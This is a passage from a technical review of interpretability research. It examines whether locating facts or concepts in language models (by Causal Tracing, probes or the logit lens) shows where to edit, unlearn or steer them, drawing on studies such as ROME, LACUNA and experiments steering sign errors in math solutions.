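| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The averages agree perfectly, because layer 6 has both the larger average tracing effect and the higher average edit success. But within each layer, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success is exactly zero. Editing every fact at layer 6 gives an average success of 0.97. Editing each fact at the layer with its largest tracing effect would move C and D to layer 20 and lower the average to 0.925, because edits to those two facts also work better at layer 6.

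The choice of layer probably explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in rewrite scores mostly because edits at layer 28, the last layer tried, did poorly. ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer except layer 28. Scores so close to the maximum also leave little variation for tracing to explain. Paraphrases are a better test because the choice of layer explained only 27.9 per cent of the variation in how well edits carried over to them. Tracing added 2.4 points there, which is more than the 0.1 it added for rewrite scores but still very little. Because the regression allowed a different relation at each layer, even those 2.4 points don't show that larger tracing effects go with better edits.

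Hase and colleagues found similar results with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with a different localization method that sets activations to zero. When they looked separately at the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where one would most expect location to matter, tracing added 0.2 points.

### Editing problems closer to tracing

Perhaps tracing failed because inserting a false fact is a different job from recalling a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore invented four other editing problems, some of them closer to what tracing measures. They tried each with ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five. In their example, the model correctly places the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain. The last column gives the most that tracing added to the explained variation with any of the four methods:

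| Problem | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original) | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing Reversal | Give the answer that the model gave when its subject was noised | 1.5 |
| Fact Erasure | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3 |
| Fact Amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1 |
| Fact Forcing | Answer "Spain" even when the subject is noised | 3.2 |

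Knowing a fact's location made almost no difference to erasing it, the task where it might be expected to help most. Tracing helped a little with Fact Forcing, but only when Hase and colleagues used fine-tuning. They attribute the improvement to the noised input, which Fact Forcing shares with Causal Tracing, because changing the target answer, or lowering its probability instead of raising it, had made no comparable difference.

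Fact Forcing has little practical use, since nobody needs a model to answer questions about a scrambled name. Even on this task, the choice of layer alone explained 63 to 70 per cent of the variation in results when the model was edited by fine-tuning. The team found that ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better.

### Why ROME works anyway

Hase and colleagues suggest that, because every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the model recalls at earlier or later layers. They summarize this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

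Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, we shouldn't expect tracing to find the best of those layers for a particular fact. The conjecture would help explain ROME's success, but it would weaken the case for using tracing to choose the layer. But it is uncertain. Meng and colleagues based it partly on evidence that a transformer's layers can be swapped with little effect, whereas Hase and colleagues say that arbitrary swaps do great damage. That would make it surprising if a fact could enter the residual stream at almost any layer.

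Tracing also suggested that edits would work best at the last token of the subject's name. This prediction has more support, since ROME does work best there on average. Hase and colleagues accept this, but note that this result too is an average and that comparing individual facts would give stronger evidence.

They also think Causal Tracing could still be right about where information is, because it answers a different question. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact while the model is running, whereas an editor needs to know which weights to change to get a different output. But this defence weakens the original argument, because if the questions are different, good edits at layer 6 are not further evidence that the model stores facts at layer 6.

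### Choosing a layer since 2023

The 2023 measurements are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-J and GPT-2 XL are old and small. But studies of newer models have mostly agreed that tracing is a poor way to choose a single layer. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each test fact at every layer of three models, then compared each fact's own best layer with the single layer that did best overall. The two did not differ significantly in 5 of 15 combinations of model and dataset, and most of the other gaps were small. One of the larger gaps was for Gemma 3 12B on the WikiBio dataset, where accuracy was 0.93 with each fact's own best layer, 0.85 with the best single layer, and 0.68 with the layer that Causal Tracing selected. The 0.93 is biased upward because each fact's best layer was chosen after seeing the results for every layer.

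Researchers can find a good fixed layer by trying edits on a separate set of facts, and Datta and colleagues found that such layers also work well for new facts. They also propose a method that needs less computation, which estimates the layer from gradients. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best layers for editing overlapped with but did not exactly match those that tracing identified, so they chose layers by measuring edits directly.

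Tracing can also give different layers for prompts meant to elicit the same fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced "Paris" to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", but to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of". A third prompt, about the city's most iconic structure, gave layer 20. These are a few chosen examples and the prompts are not exact paraphrases, but an editor would have no obvious way to choose among the three layers.

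Some results are more favourable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that the layers and word positions with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. The agreement is again between averages, which Hase and colleagues did not dispute. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared three ways of choosing which layers to edit in an image-and-text model. Edits succeeded 94.8 per cent of the time in the last three layers, 95.2 per cent in layers chosen by tracing, and 96.0 per cent in layers chosen separately for each input. The last method generalized slightly less well on one measure and slightly better on another, so the way of choosing layers made little difference.

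*Moir* (2026), which introduces a new editing method, still justifies its choice of layers with tracing effects averaged over 100 prompts. Choosing layers this way may well produce good edits, since averages often lead to the early-to-middle layers where editing tends to work. But showing that those layers are better than others would require trying the others too.

### Localization for unlearning

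Unlearning means removing particular information, such as someone's phone number, from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. Location may matter more for unlearning than for editing, because unlearning has failed if someone can recover the old information. An edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer, even if the old one remains somewhere inside.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that Hase and colleagues tested the wrong kind of localization. Causal Tracing selects components by their effect on the output, so it may favour those that only extract a fact and format it as an answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLPs that first add the fact to the residual stream, which they call the fact-lookup mechanism. Using a dataset of athletes and their sports, they trained probes to read the sport at every layer and chose the layers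 where accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers so that the model gave a different sport for each chosen athlete.

They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, comparing it with edits at places chosen by tracing, edits at random places, and edits of the entire model. When they asked about the athletes in multiple-choice form, the fact-lookup edits gave the new answer more often than any other method, by more than 40 per cent. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and checked whether the models recovered the sports of the other half. Up to 63 per cent of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after fact-lookup edits. Edits guided by tracing often did no better than edits of the entire model, which fits the 2023 result.

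This is good evidence that some ways of locating a mechanism are more useful than others, but its scope is limited. The methods did about equally well when the team edited every athlete in a sport, and relearning was informative only in the task with selected athletes. Guo and colleagues also chose one set of layers for a whole group of facts, and did not test whether differences in location between facts predict which edits will last.

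Later studies gained more control by deciding in advance where a model would store new information. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained two models on facts about fictitious authors. They let the facts to be forgotten change only a random 10 per cent of the MLPs' value vectors, which are the vectors that an MLP's neurons add to the residual stream. They then tried to remove these facts by updating either the same vectors or another random 10 per cent. With all four unlearning methods tested, updating the vectors that stored the facts gave no significantly better balance between forgetting and retention (all p-values were above 0.3). With five random seeds per comparison, the study could have missed a modest advantage but should have detected a large one.

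*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset et al., 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion with a similar design. The team planted invented personal details in known weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, then measured whether unlearning methods changed those weights more than others, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the existing method that forgot best, scored only 0.515. A simple method that was given the locations of those weights forgot about as well and did less damage to the model's general abilities. It also leaked the fewest addresses after the team retrained the model on other personal details, though SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences.

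The two studies may both be right. Lee and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention, while Boglioni and colleagues also tried to recover the removed information, and changing the correct weights may matter mainly for making the removal last. *LACUNA* also put the details to be forgotten and those to be kept in separate weights, which makes it easier to remove one without harming the other. But its main comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from knowing the location, because the informed method also used a different training objective from SimNPO. A fairer comparison would have restricted the same method to an equal number of random weights, the control Lee and colleagues used.

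In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the place that stores a fact is the better place to change it. They planted 36 facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's ordinary weights or in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained separately. A localization score distinguished the two kinds of storage almost perfectly (0.981 on the same kind of scale as *LACUNA*'s). But as in the invented table above, one place was nearly always better to change, wherever the fact was stored. Updating the adapter gave the better result for 35 of the 36 facts, so the place that stored a fact was the better place to change it for only 17.

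Qian and colleagues propose choosing which weights to update by predicting the update's effects, including damage to other knowledge. In a comparison on facts about fictitious authors, their full method scored 0.033 and 0.162 higher than selection by storage location under two unlearning objectives, but only 0.005 and 0.007 higher than random selection. The comparison combined results from separate evaluations, which makes small differences unreliable, but random weights again did better than weights chosen for storing the information.

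The outcome may also depend on how a model represents the information, not only where. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) used the same data and three unlearning methods throughout and varied only the model. Models consistently lost less of the knowledge they were meant to keep when it shared less structure with the knowledge to be forgotten. An unlearning method could therefore change exactly the right weights and still damage other knowledge that depends on them.

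### What would settle it

The best current evidence is against using Causal Tracing to choose which layer to edit for each fact. For unlearning, it is not yet known whether a better localization method would help, and if so, whether it would help the model forget the targeted knowledge, retain its other knowledge, or make the removal last.

A decisive experiment would record a predicted layer for each of several hundred held-out facts before any editing. The researchers would then make the same kind of edit at the predicted layer, at the best fixed layer found on other facts, and at a random layer, changing the same number of weights each time. They would score the edits on reworded questions and after attempts at relearning, because results on these tests vary enough to reveal a difference. Some of the facts should be planted in known weights, so that researchers can tell whether localization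 found the wrong place or found the right place but editing there didn't help. Others should come from ordinary training, because planted facts may behave differently. If edits at the predicted layers worked better than edits at the fixed layer, localization would have shown where to edit. If they worked better only than edits at random layers, a few trial edits could have provided the same guidance.

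## Does the layer where a concept is readable show where to steer?

As with editing, a team that wants to steer a model towards writing more positive reviews has to choose a layer, and probes seem to offer an easy way to choose one. If sentiment is easiest to read at layer 20, that may also be the best place to change it. Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact was little help in choosing where to edit it. Steering could be different, because it changes the activations that a probe reads, whereas editing changes weights.

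### How researchers choose a steering layer

One common method is to train a probe at every layer and steer where the probe is most accurate. An early version is inference-time intervention, a 2023 method for making models more truthful. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) describes it as training a probe on each attention head and steering the heads whose probes do best on validation data. This approach relies on the most readable places also being the most steerable, but using it doesn't test this unless someone also steers where the probes did poorly.

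Researchers can instead choose a layer by its estimated effect on the model's answer, for example with patching. They then predict that the layers that matter most when the model runs normally also give the most control. Testing this prediction, too, requires comparing steering at the chosen layer with steering at others.

Many researchers try steering at each layer in turn and keep the one that works best. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) chooses its standard layer for each behaviour this way. Such a sweep doesn't test any prediction about where the model represents a concept. It does show which layer to steer at, as long as the team then measures the chosen layer on new prompts, because the best of 32 layers' scores is likely to be partly luck.

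### Where probes and steering peak

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, measured both probing and steering across the layers of three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognize five emotions, using 375 samples. They then steered the models' writing towards joy, anger or sadness, one layer at a time, and a separate classifier judged the emotion of the text. Layer numbers start at 0:

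| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Adding the joy direction at layer 27 of Qwen raised the classifier's average probability of joy by 0.02, the same as a random direction did. Adding it at layer 18 raised the probability by 0.15, and adding it at four layers together raised it by 0.55. The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues report compares steering at four layers with steering at layer 27 alone. The effect at layer 18 alone was about seven times as large as at layer 27, but this ratio is very uncertain because the true effect at layer 27 could be zero.

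Before running the comparison, they decided to count probing and steering as separate if probe accuracy and steering effect peaked at least five layers apart, or if the correlation between them was below 0.30. All three models met the first condition, and none met the second. More readable layers therefore tended to steer better, even though the most readable layer was not the best one to steer.

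In Qwen, the gap between the best layers for probing and steering may also matter less than it seems. The probe had already reached 95 per cent of its best accuracy at layer 20, the best layer for steering, so a team that chose the earliest layer within 5 per cent of the probe's peak accuracy would have steered at the right layer. But this rule would fail for MiniCPM, where probing peaked nine layers before steering did.

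Wang and colleagues explain the Qwen result with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into scores for tokens, as if the model had to answer from there. Up to layer 22, the word for the target emotion ranked around ten-thousandth. At layer 23 it jumped to the top two. They suggest that steering works best just before this jump, when the model represents the emotion but does not yet rank words for it highly. They had registered three hypotheses about the order of these events, and two held. But two of the three were that the jump would come before the probe neared its peak and that it would come after, so one of them was almost certain to hold.

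They also propose a rule for predicting the best layer:

steering effect at layer L ∝ max(0, p(L) − θ) × max(0, N − L − τ)

Here p(L) is the probe's accuracy at layer L and N is the number of the last layer. The concept must be readable enough (above θ), and enough layers must remain (more than τ) to act on the change. Wang and colleagues chose θ and τ separately for each model to bring the rule's prediction as close as possible to that model's measured steering peak. The rule then gave layer 20 for Qwen, which matched the peak, and layer 16 for Phi-4, which was off by one. For MiniCPM it gave layer 10, nine layers too early.

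The rule has two adjustable numbers for each model, θ and τ, so its successes are weak evidence of how it would do on a new model. The failure on MiniCPM is more informative because no choice of θ and τ could have avoided it. After the layer where the probe's accuracy peaks, accuracy is lower and fewer layers remain, so the product can't be larger there. The rule therefore never puts the steering peak after the probing peak, but MiniCPM's steering peak does come after it.

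Wang and colleagues advise steering between about 0.5 and 0.75 of the way through a model, because all three steering peaks fell between 0.48 and 0.74. But three depths picked at random would be this close together about one time in six. When the team steered MiniCPM towards joy at four layers in or near this range, the probability of joy rose by only 0.02, and the true effect could have been zero. Wang and colleagues call the range a general feature of these networks, but three models are too few to support that claim. The range is still a reasonable place to start a search.

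### The same layer with a different direction

Steering can also fail at a readable layer because the direction is wrong. Suppose one number in the activations is the sum of a review's sentiment and its length, and another is only the length. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves only sentiment. Steering along the probe's direction would raise the first number and lower the second, so it would also give the model a false signal about length. The difference between the average activations for positive and negative reviews involves only the first number, so it is a better steering direction here, even though it is a worse probe.

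Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three text models. They built a series of directions that runs from something close to the best probe to the plain difference between averages:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the two averages, Σ describes how much activations vary among examples of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for this variation, as the probe in the example does. When λ is very large, the direction is almost exactly Δμ. Stronger steering tends to increase every kind of effect, so Sadeghi and Becker compared the directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

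For both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three models, the best steering direction was closer to the difference between averages than the best probe was. The same held for 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exact best direction varied more. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 per cent better than the difference between averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched.

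Sadeghi and Becker chose their main layer in advance, at about 44 per cent of each model's depth. In every model, that layer's average probe score was within 0.004 of the best layer's, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When layers' scores are this close, they give almost no reason to prefer one layer for steering.

Bajwa and Poesio found an exception to the pattern for directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a trained classifier detected deception and high-stakes situations best, while the difference between averages steered them best. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the results were reversed, which they attribute partly to the data. They also found that the best layer for steering could come well before the best layer for detection. But they measured steering both by how the model perceived a text and by how it behaved, and these measures sometimes conflicted.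 The best layer for steering a concept may therefore depend on whether someone wants to change the model's perception or its behavior.

### Whether one best layer exists

The best layer may also depend on the prompt. Gadgil and colleagues steered two older chat models towards 13 behaviours, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions for each. For every question, they measured how steadily the model's preference for the target answer grew as they increased the steering strength. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers from the standard layer in Llama-2-7B and 6.5 in Qwen-1.5-14B. Using each question's own best layer increased the measured effect by 55 and 86 per cent respectively.

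These gains are an upper limit, since the team found each question's best layer by trying every layer on that question. But the team also trained a small network to predict the best layer from the text of the prompt. On questions the network had not seen, steering at the predicted layers consistently beat steering at the standard layer, so the variation between prompts is at least partly predictable. The team trained the network on the results of steering at each layer, not on probe accuracy, so its success doesn't show that readable layers are good places to steer.

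Diffusion language models write by refining a whole passage over many steps, so a researcher has to decide when to steer as well as where. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, used SAE features to follow how topic, sentiment and style emerged in four of these models. In a small model called MDLM, topic was half formed after 2 per cent of the steps and sentiment after 23 per cent. Zhou and colleagues then steered most strongly while each attribute was forming, which gave a better balance between control and text quality than steering equally at every step.

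They also derived a prediction from a simplified model of the process. If steering at each step has a different effect and reduces quality by a different amount, the best strength at a step is proportional to the effect divided by the loss in quality. Attributes that form in a short burst should then gain the most from good timing, and in their experiments they did. This is good evidence that reading a model can help with steering it, although the useful signal was how quickly an attribute was appearing rather than how readable it was. Guo and colleagues used a similar signal for unlearning when they chose the layers where probe accuracy rose fastest.

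### Wrong signs in determinants and integrals

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* tests this more directly, because the behaviour it examines occurs at a single token. In one example, the team asked Qwen-2.5-72B for the determinant of a 4×4 matrix. The model got every number right but wrote a minus before the third term where the method requires a plus. The term therefore contributed +120 instead of −120, and the model answered 323 instead of 83.

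The team collected sign errors from five models: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B, Phi-4 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The models attempted 11,675 determinant problems and 6,470 integrals that require integration by parts, a method that introduces a minus sign each time it is applied. A language model acting as a judge identified the first wrong value in each failed solution and kept the solution only if that value had the right size but the wrong sign. A second judge could reject cases, and a person decided the ambiguous ones. The team also collected correct solutions and marked a comparable sign in each.

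This produced 3,253 cases. The team used 1,000 of them, the discovery cases, to choose layers, a steering direction and pass marks. It held out the other 2,253 for the main tests. These came from a separate batch of problems, after the team had removed any that overlapped with the first batch.

For each case, the team gave the model its own solution again, up to the token just before the sign. The team then used the logit lens to measure the lead at each layer, meaning the logit of the sign the model had written minus the logit of the other sign. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for 70 to 100 per cent of errors, depending on the model and task.

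These percentages leave out errors where the final lead was below 2 logits, which changes the figures a great deal for some models. In Mistral's determinants, 95 per cent of the remaining errors peaked late, compared with 52 per cent of all held-out errors.

To find out which layers wrote the sign, the team calculated how much each MLP added to the lead. It selected two or three layers near the end of each model, such as layers 77 and 79 of Llama's 80. Some, which the team calls stamps, pushed towards minus even when the model wrote a plus. Others, called amplifiers, pushed towards whichever sign the model was about to write. None of the selected layers pushed towards plus when the model wrote a minus, so the team concentrated on removing minuses.

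### Subtracting the minus direction

The steering direction came from the vectors that the model uses to turn its final activations into logits. The team subtracted the vector for "+" from the vector for "−", adjusted the result for the model's final rescaling step, and gave it length 1. Calling this direction d and the output of a selected MLP h, the intervention was

h ← h − α(h·d)d

The product h·d is the amount that the MLP pushes towards minus. If it is 5, setting α to 1 reduces it to 0, and setting α to 3 turns it into −10, a push towards plus. The team steered two layers in each model at the token before the sign. With α = 3, the held-out results were:

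| Model | Determinant errors that peaked late | Wrong minuses flipped, determinants | Wrong minuses flipped, integrals | Correct minuses broken, determinants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) | 70 of 93 (75%) |
| Mistral | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) | 53 of 90 (59%) |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) | 2 of 137 (1%) |
| Llama | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) | 74 of 76 (97%) |
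| Qwen | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) | 49 of 123 (40%) |

(The first column covers both batches and leaves out errors with small leads.)

Phi-4 was by far the hardest model to steer, but it should have been the easiest if late peaks showed where steering would work. At the other extreme, the 93 per cent for Llama's integrals is based on 14 errors, so the true rate could be anywhere from about two thirds to nearly 100 per cent.

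Random directions of the same size flipped only 1 of 923 wrong minuses across both batches, so general disruption does not explain the flips. Correct answers served as another control. In Llama, the intervention broke nearly all the correct minuses on determinants and none of the 54 correct pluses. It therefore changes minuses into pluses whether or not they are mistakes, as expected from a direction built from the two signs. Using it to correct a solution would require already knowing which sign was wrong.

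The result was less clean in Mistral, where the intervention also turned 26 of the 32 correct pluses on determinants into errors. This may be because the formula reverses the direction in which a layer was already pushing. If a layer was pushing towards plus, setting α to 3 makes it push towards minus.

The team scored only the sign itself. It could not check at scale whether the models then reached the right answer, because at high steering strengths their full solutions often ended without a readable answer.

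All these flips came from the last few layers, where Wang and colleagues found that steering emotion did almost nothing. The two results are compatible, because changing one sign only requires changing the next token's logits, which the last layers can do directly. The tone of a passage depends on many word choices, and earlier layers probably influence those more. If so, no single depth will be best for every kind of steering.

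### The scorecard

Between 31 August and 15 September 2026, the team preregistered six predictions for each of the five models. It withdrew one pass mark for Gemma before measuring anything, which left 29 checks, and 23 passed. These six failed:

| Model | Prediction | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Errors peak at layer 55 or later | 50% on each task | 43% and 40% |
| Gemma | Layers 55 and 58 push towards the written sign | Both above 0 | +0.91 and −0.35 |
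| Gemma | The direction separates minuses from pluses in a stated order | Correct order at the chosen layers | Reversed at layers 58 and 60 |
| Gemma | Ablating the chosen layers together lowers the lead | By 1.5 logits, and by more than random layers do in 30% of cases | 1.24 logits, 26% of cases |
| Mistral | Errors peak at layer 30 or later | 60% on integrals | 56% |
| Qwen | The direction separates minuses from pluses in a stated order | Correct order at layers 75 and 78 | Reversed at both |

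The team calls Qwen's failure a miss and the other five near misses. "Near miss" seems too lenient for one of Gemma's failures, which is the same kind of reversal as Qwen's.

In its scorecard, *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* attributes Gemma's failures to fixing layers 55 and 58 in advance, when the held-out data later pointed to 58 and 60. But elsewhere the paper lists 58 and 60 as the layers fixed in advance, and the Gemma flips reported above come from steering those two. If the scorecard is right, the team chose layer 60 after seeing held-out data, so Gemma's flips are weaker evidence than those of the other models.

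The score also excludes the most striking result, Llama's on integrals. The team registered those tests in a separate document, and 11 of the 12 checks passed. One of the 23 passes in this score, for steering Llama on determinants, was exploratory because the team added that test after fixing its plan. Without it, the score is 22 of 28.

Phi-4 passed all six checks, partly because the team had predicted that steering it would fail. The team set its pass marks using the discovery cases, where steering had flipped only 2 of Phi-4's 91 wrong minus signs. The prediction did not follow from where Phi-4 writes the sign. The held-out test is good evidence that Phi-4 also resists steering on new problems, but not that anyone could have predicted this before steering the model.

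### Why Phi-4 resisted

The team offers two reasons. One is that Phi-4's wrong signs had a much larger lead. In the discovery determinants, the median lead was 17.8 logits, compared with about 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen and less in Mistral. Steering removed a little over 40 per cent of the lead, which was rarely enough to flip the sign. The only two discovery errors that flipped had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

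The other reason is redundancy. About 15 of Phi-4's MLPs pushed towards the written sign on determinants, and the two the team steered supplied only 19 per cent of the MLPs' total push. Even ablating all 15 lowered the lead by only 1.3 logits on average. Much stronger steering of a single layer, with α = 12, flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors, so the direction does have some effect in Phi-4.

The team developed this explanation from discovery cases alone, after finding that Phi-4 resisted steering, and labels it exploratory. Some of the team's other results don't fit it well. A large lead alone can't prevent steering, since Llama's correct determinant answers had a median lead of 26 logits and the intervention still broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs across both batches. The ten discovery errors in Qwen's integrals had a median lead of 17.3, and three of them flipped.

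The team also suggests that stamps are easier to steer than amplifiers. The results for Llama contradict this, because Llama's last layer is the clearest amplifier in the study and its integrals had the highest flip rate.

There is also reason to doubt that the team had located the sign correctly in Phi-4. Ablating the five layers it had identified lowered the lead on held-out determinants by 0.19 logits, while ablating five random layers lowered it by 2.70 on average. The team calls Phi-4 the best-localized model because its errors peaked late most often, but this measures only when the lead peaks. Measured by the share of the total contribution that comes from a few layers, Phi-4 is among the least localized. The sign errors therefore show clearly that a late peak doesn't guarantee control, but they are weaker evidence about localization in general.

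A simple calculation suggests the team might have predicted Phi-4's resistance. Apart from some rescaling, the final lead is the sum of what all the layers add to it. If later layers do not react, setting α to 3 subtracts three times what each steered layer added, so the sign should flip if the steered layers supplied more than a third of the lead. In Phi-4's held-out determinants, the two layers added 1.67 and 1.16 logits on average. Three times their sum is 8.5, and steering lowered the lead by 8.0. Since the average lead was about 19.5, most of the minus signs did not flip.

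All the numbers needed for this prediction are available without steering the model. But the calculation works less well for Llama, where layer 79 added 1.72 logits on average and removing its push once lowered the lead by only 0.86. The explanation was also fitted to known results, so it would need to be tested on other models.

### Naming the layer in advance

On present evidence, probe accuracy is a poor way to choose the best layer for steering. It can rule out layers where a concept is barely readable, but it often leaves many layers with nearly equal scores, and the top-scoring layer may be too early or too late. Steering at different layers and comparing the results on separate prompts is more reliable, when a team has the resources to do it.

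A rule that could predict the right layer to steer from readings alone would settle the question. To test one, researchers would fix the rule and all its numbers using existing models, then apply it to several new models and concepts before anyone had steered them. They would compare steering at the predicted layer with steering at the most readable layer, a random layer, a fixed middle layer, and the layer that worked best in a sweep on separate prompts. Every comparison should use the same number of layers and cause the same amount of change on unrelated text, as in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

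The rule should also be used to predict which models will be hard to steer. For sign errors, this means recording a predicted flip rate for each new model, based on its leads and on what each layer adds, before any steering, even on the discovery cases. If the predicted layers did about as well as the best layers found by the sweeps, and the predicted rates identified the next model that is as hard to steer as Phi-4, then readings would have shown where to steer. The readings would have added nothing if steering at the fixed middle layer worked just as well.

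## Does a successful intervention confirm the explanation behind it?

ROME edits usually succeeded whether or not tracing had located the fact at the edited layer, so their success was little evidence of where the fact was stored. Interpretability researchers still often rely on such successes. To test the theory that a component C carries a concept X, they change C and count the theory as confirmed if behaviour related to X changes as expected.

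How strongly a successful intervention supports the explanation behind it depends on how likely success would be if the explanation were false. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain attention head carries truthfulness and that, if it does, an edit to the head will succeed 90 per cent of the time. If edits to heads without that role succeed only 5 per cent of the time, success is 18 times as likely when the explanation is true as when it is false, and the team should raise its estimate from 20 to 82 per cent. If edits to heads without that role succeed 75 per cent of the time, success is only 1.2 times as likely, and the estimate should rise to 23 per cent.

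The team sees the same result in both cases. It can't tell them apart by repeating the edit on new prompts, because an edit that works for the wrong reason will usually work again. The team has to try the edit instead on heads that its theory does not single out.

### Truthfulness in 16 attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this with inference-time intervention. They used Alpaca-7B, an older model, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They used probes to select the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads that best distinguished truthful answers from false ones, then steered each head along the difference between its average activations on the two kinds of answer. Other language models scored the resulting answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Wang and Veitch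 multiplied the two scores because a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful.

As a control, they steered 16 randomly chosen heads in the same way, and repeated this with 16 different random sets. Steering the selected heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), while steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This looks like good evidence that the selected heads are special.

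But the choice of heads and the steering vectors came from the same activations. Where a probe does badly, the difference between the averages may be mostly noise, which would make it a poor steering vector. The random heads may have failed only because they received bad vectors.

Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained the edit on pairs of answers to the same question, so that the truthful answer became more probable relative to the false one. In each layer, the edit adds this vector to the residual stream:

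(a · o) × Σ Wₕbₕ

Here o is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, Wₕ is the matrix through which head h writes to the residual stream, and bₕ is the vector that the edit adds at head h. Training finds a and bₕ. Setting bₕ to zero at all but the chosen heads confines the edit to those heads.

Training the edit without confining it to particular heads made the model's answers almost perfectly truthful and informative. Confining it to the 16 selected heads worked about as well. But confining it to 16 random heads often worked just as well, even though steering those same heads had done little. Without the test on random heads, the result for the selected heads would have seemed like very strong evidence for the theory.

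They also tried the edit on 24 randomly drawn heads, one at a time. On five of them it worked as well as the unconfined edit, and none of those five had an accurate probe. This would explain why the random sets did so well. If about one head in five is enough by itself, a random set of 16 has about a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one. The edit to the selected heads was therefore almost certain to succeed whether or not the probes had found anything.

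The random heads may look better than they should because the vector a is applied to the output of every head in the layer, so an edit at a random head can use information about truthfulness from the other heads. If each edit could use only the output of the chosen heads, a difference between the selected heads and the random ones might appear. But the edit to the selected heads could also use the output of every head in the layer, so its success doesn't show that the information was in those heads.

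The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice scores, which depend on the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may have a special role in what the model "knows" rather than in what it writes, though they don't consider the evidence rigorous. The first experiment also shows that accurate probes identify heads where simple steering works. But monitoring only those 16 heads for truthfulness could miss changes made through many other heads.

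### When part of an activation does more than the whole

A trained edit can add something to the model that the model never computes on its own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a single direction can have the same problem, even though patching only copies activations that the model produced.

Suppose a component outputs two numbers. The first is 2 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, but raising it would make the model more likely to answer "positive". The component therefore doesn't affect the model's normal answers. Copying both numbers from a positive review, (2, 0), into the run on a negative review, (0, 0), won't change the answer because the second number is still 0.

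Now suppose the researcher patches only the diagonal direction, along which both numbers rise together. This copies the sum of the two numbers, 2, from the positive review and keeps their difference, 0, from the negative review, so the patched activation is (1, 1). The second number has risen from 0 to 1, which moves the answer towards "positive". The direction distinguishes positive reviews from negative ones and changes the answer as predicted, even though the component normally has no effect on the answer. Makelov and colleagues call the first number's direction disconnected and the second number's direction dormant.

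Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 Small, using the name task. A typical sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John giving milk to someone, so the model should name Mary. Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to choose the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups but seemed to contribute little. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction carrying the signal in that MLP and, for comparison, in the residual stream.

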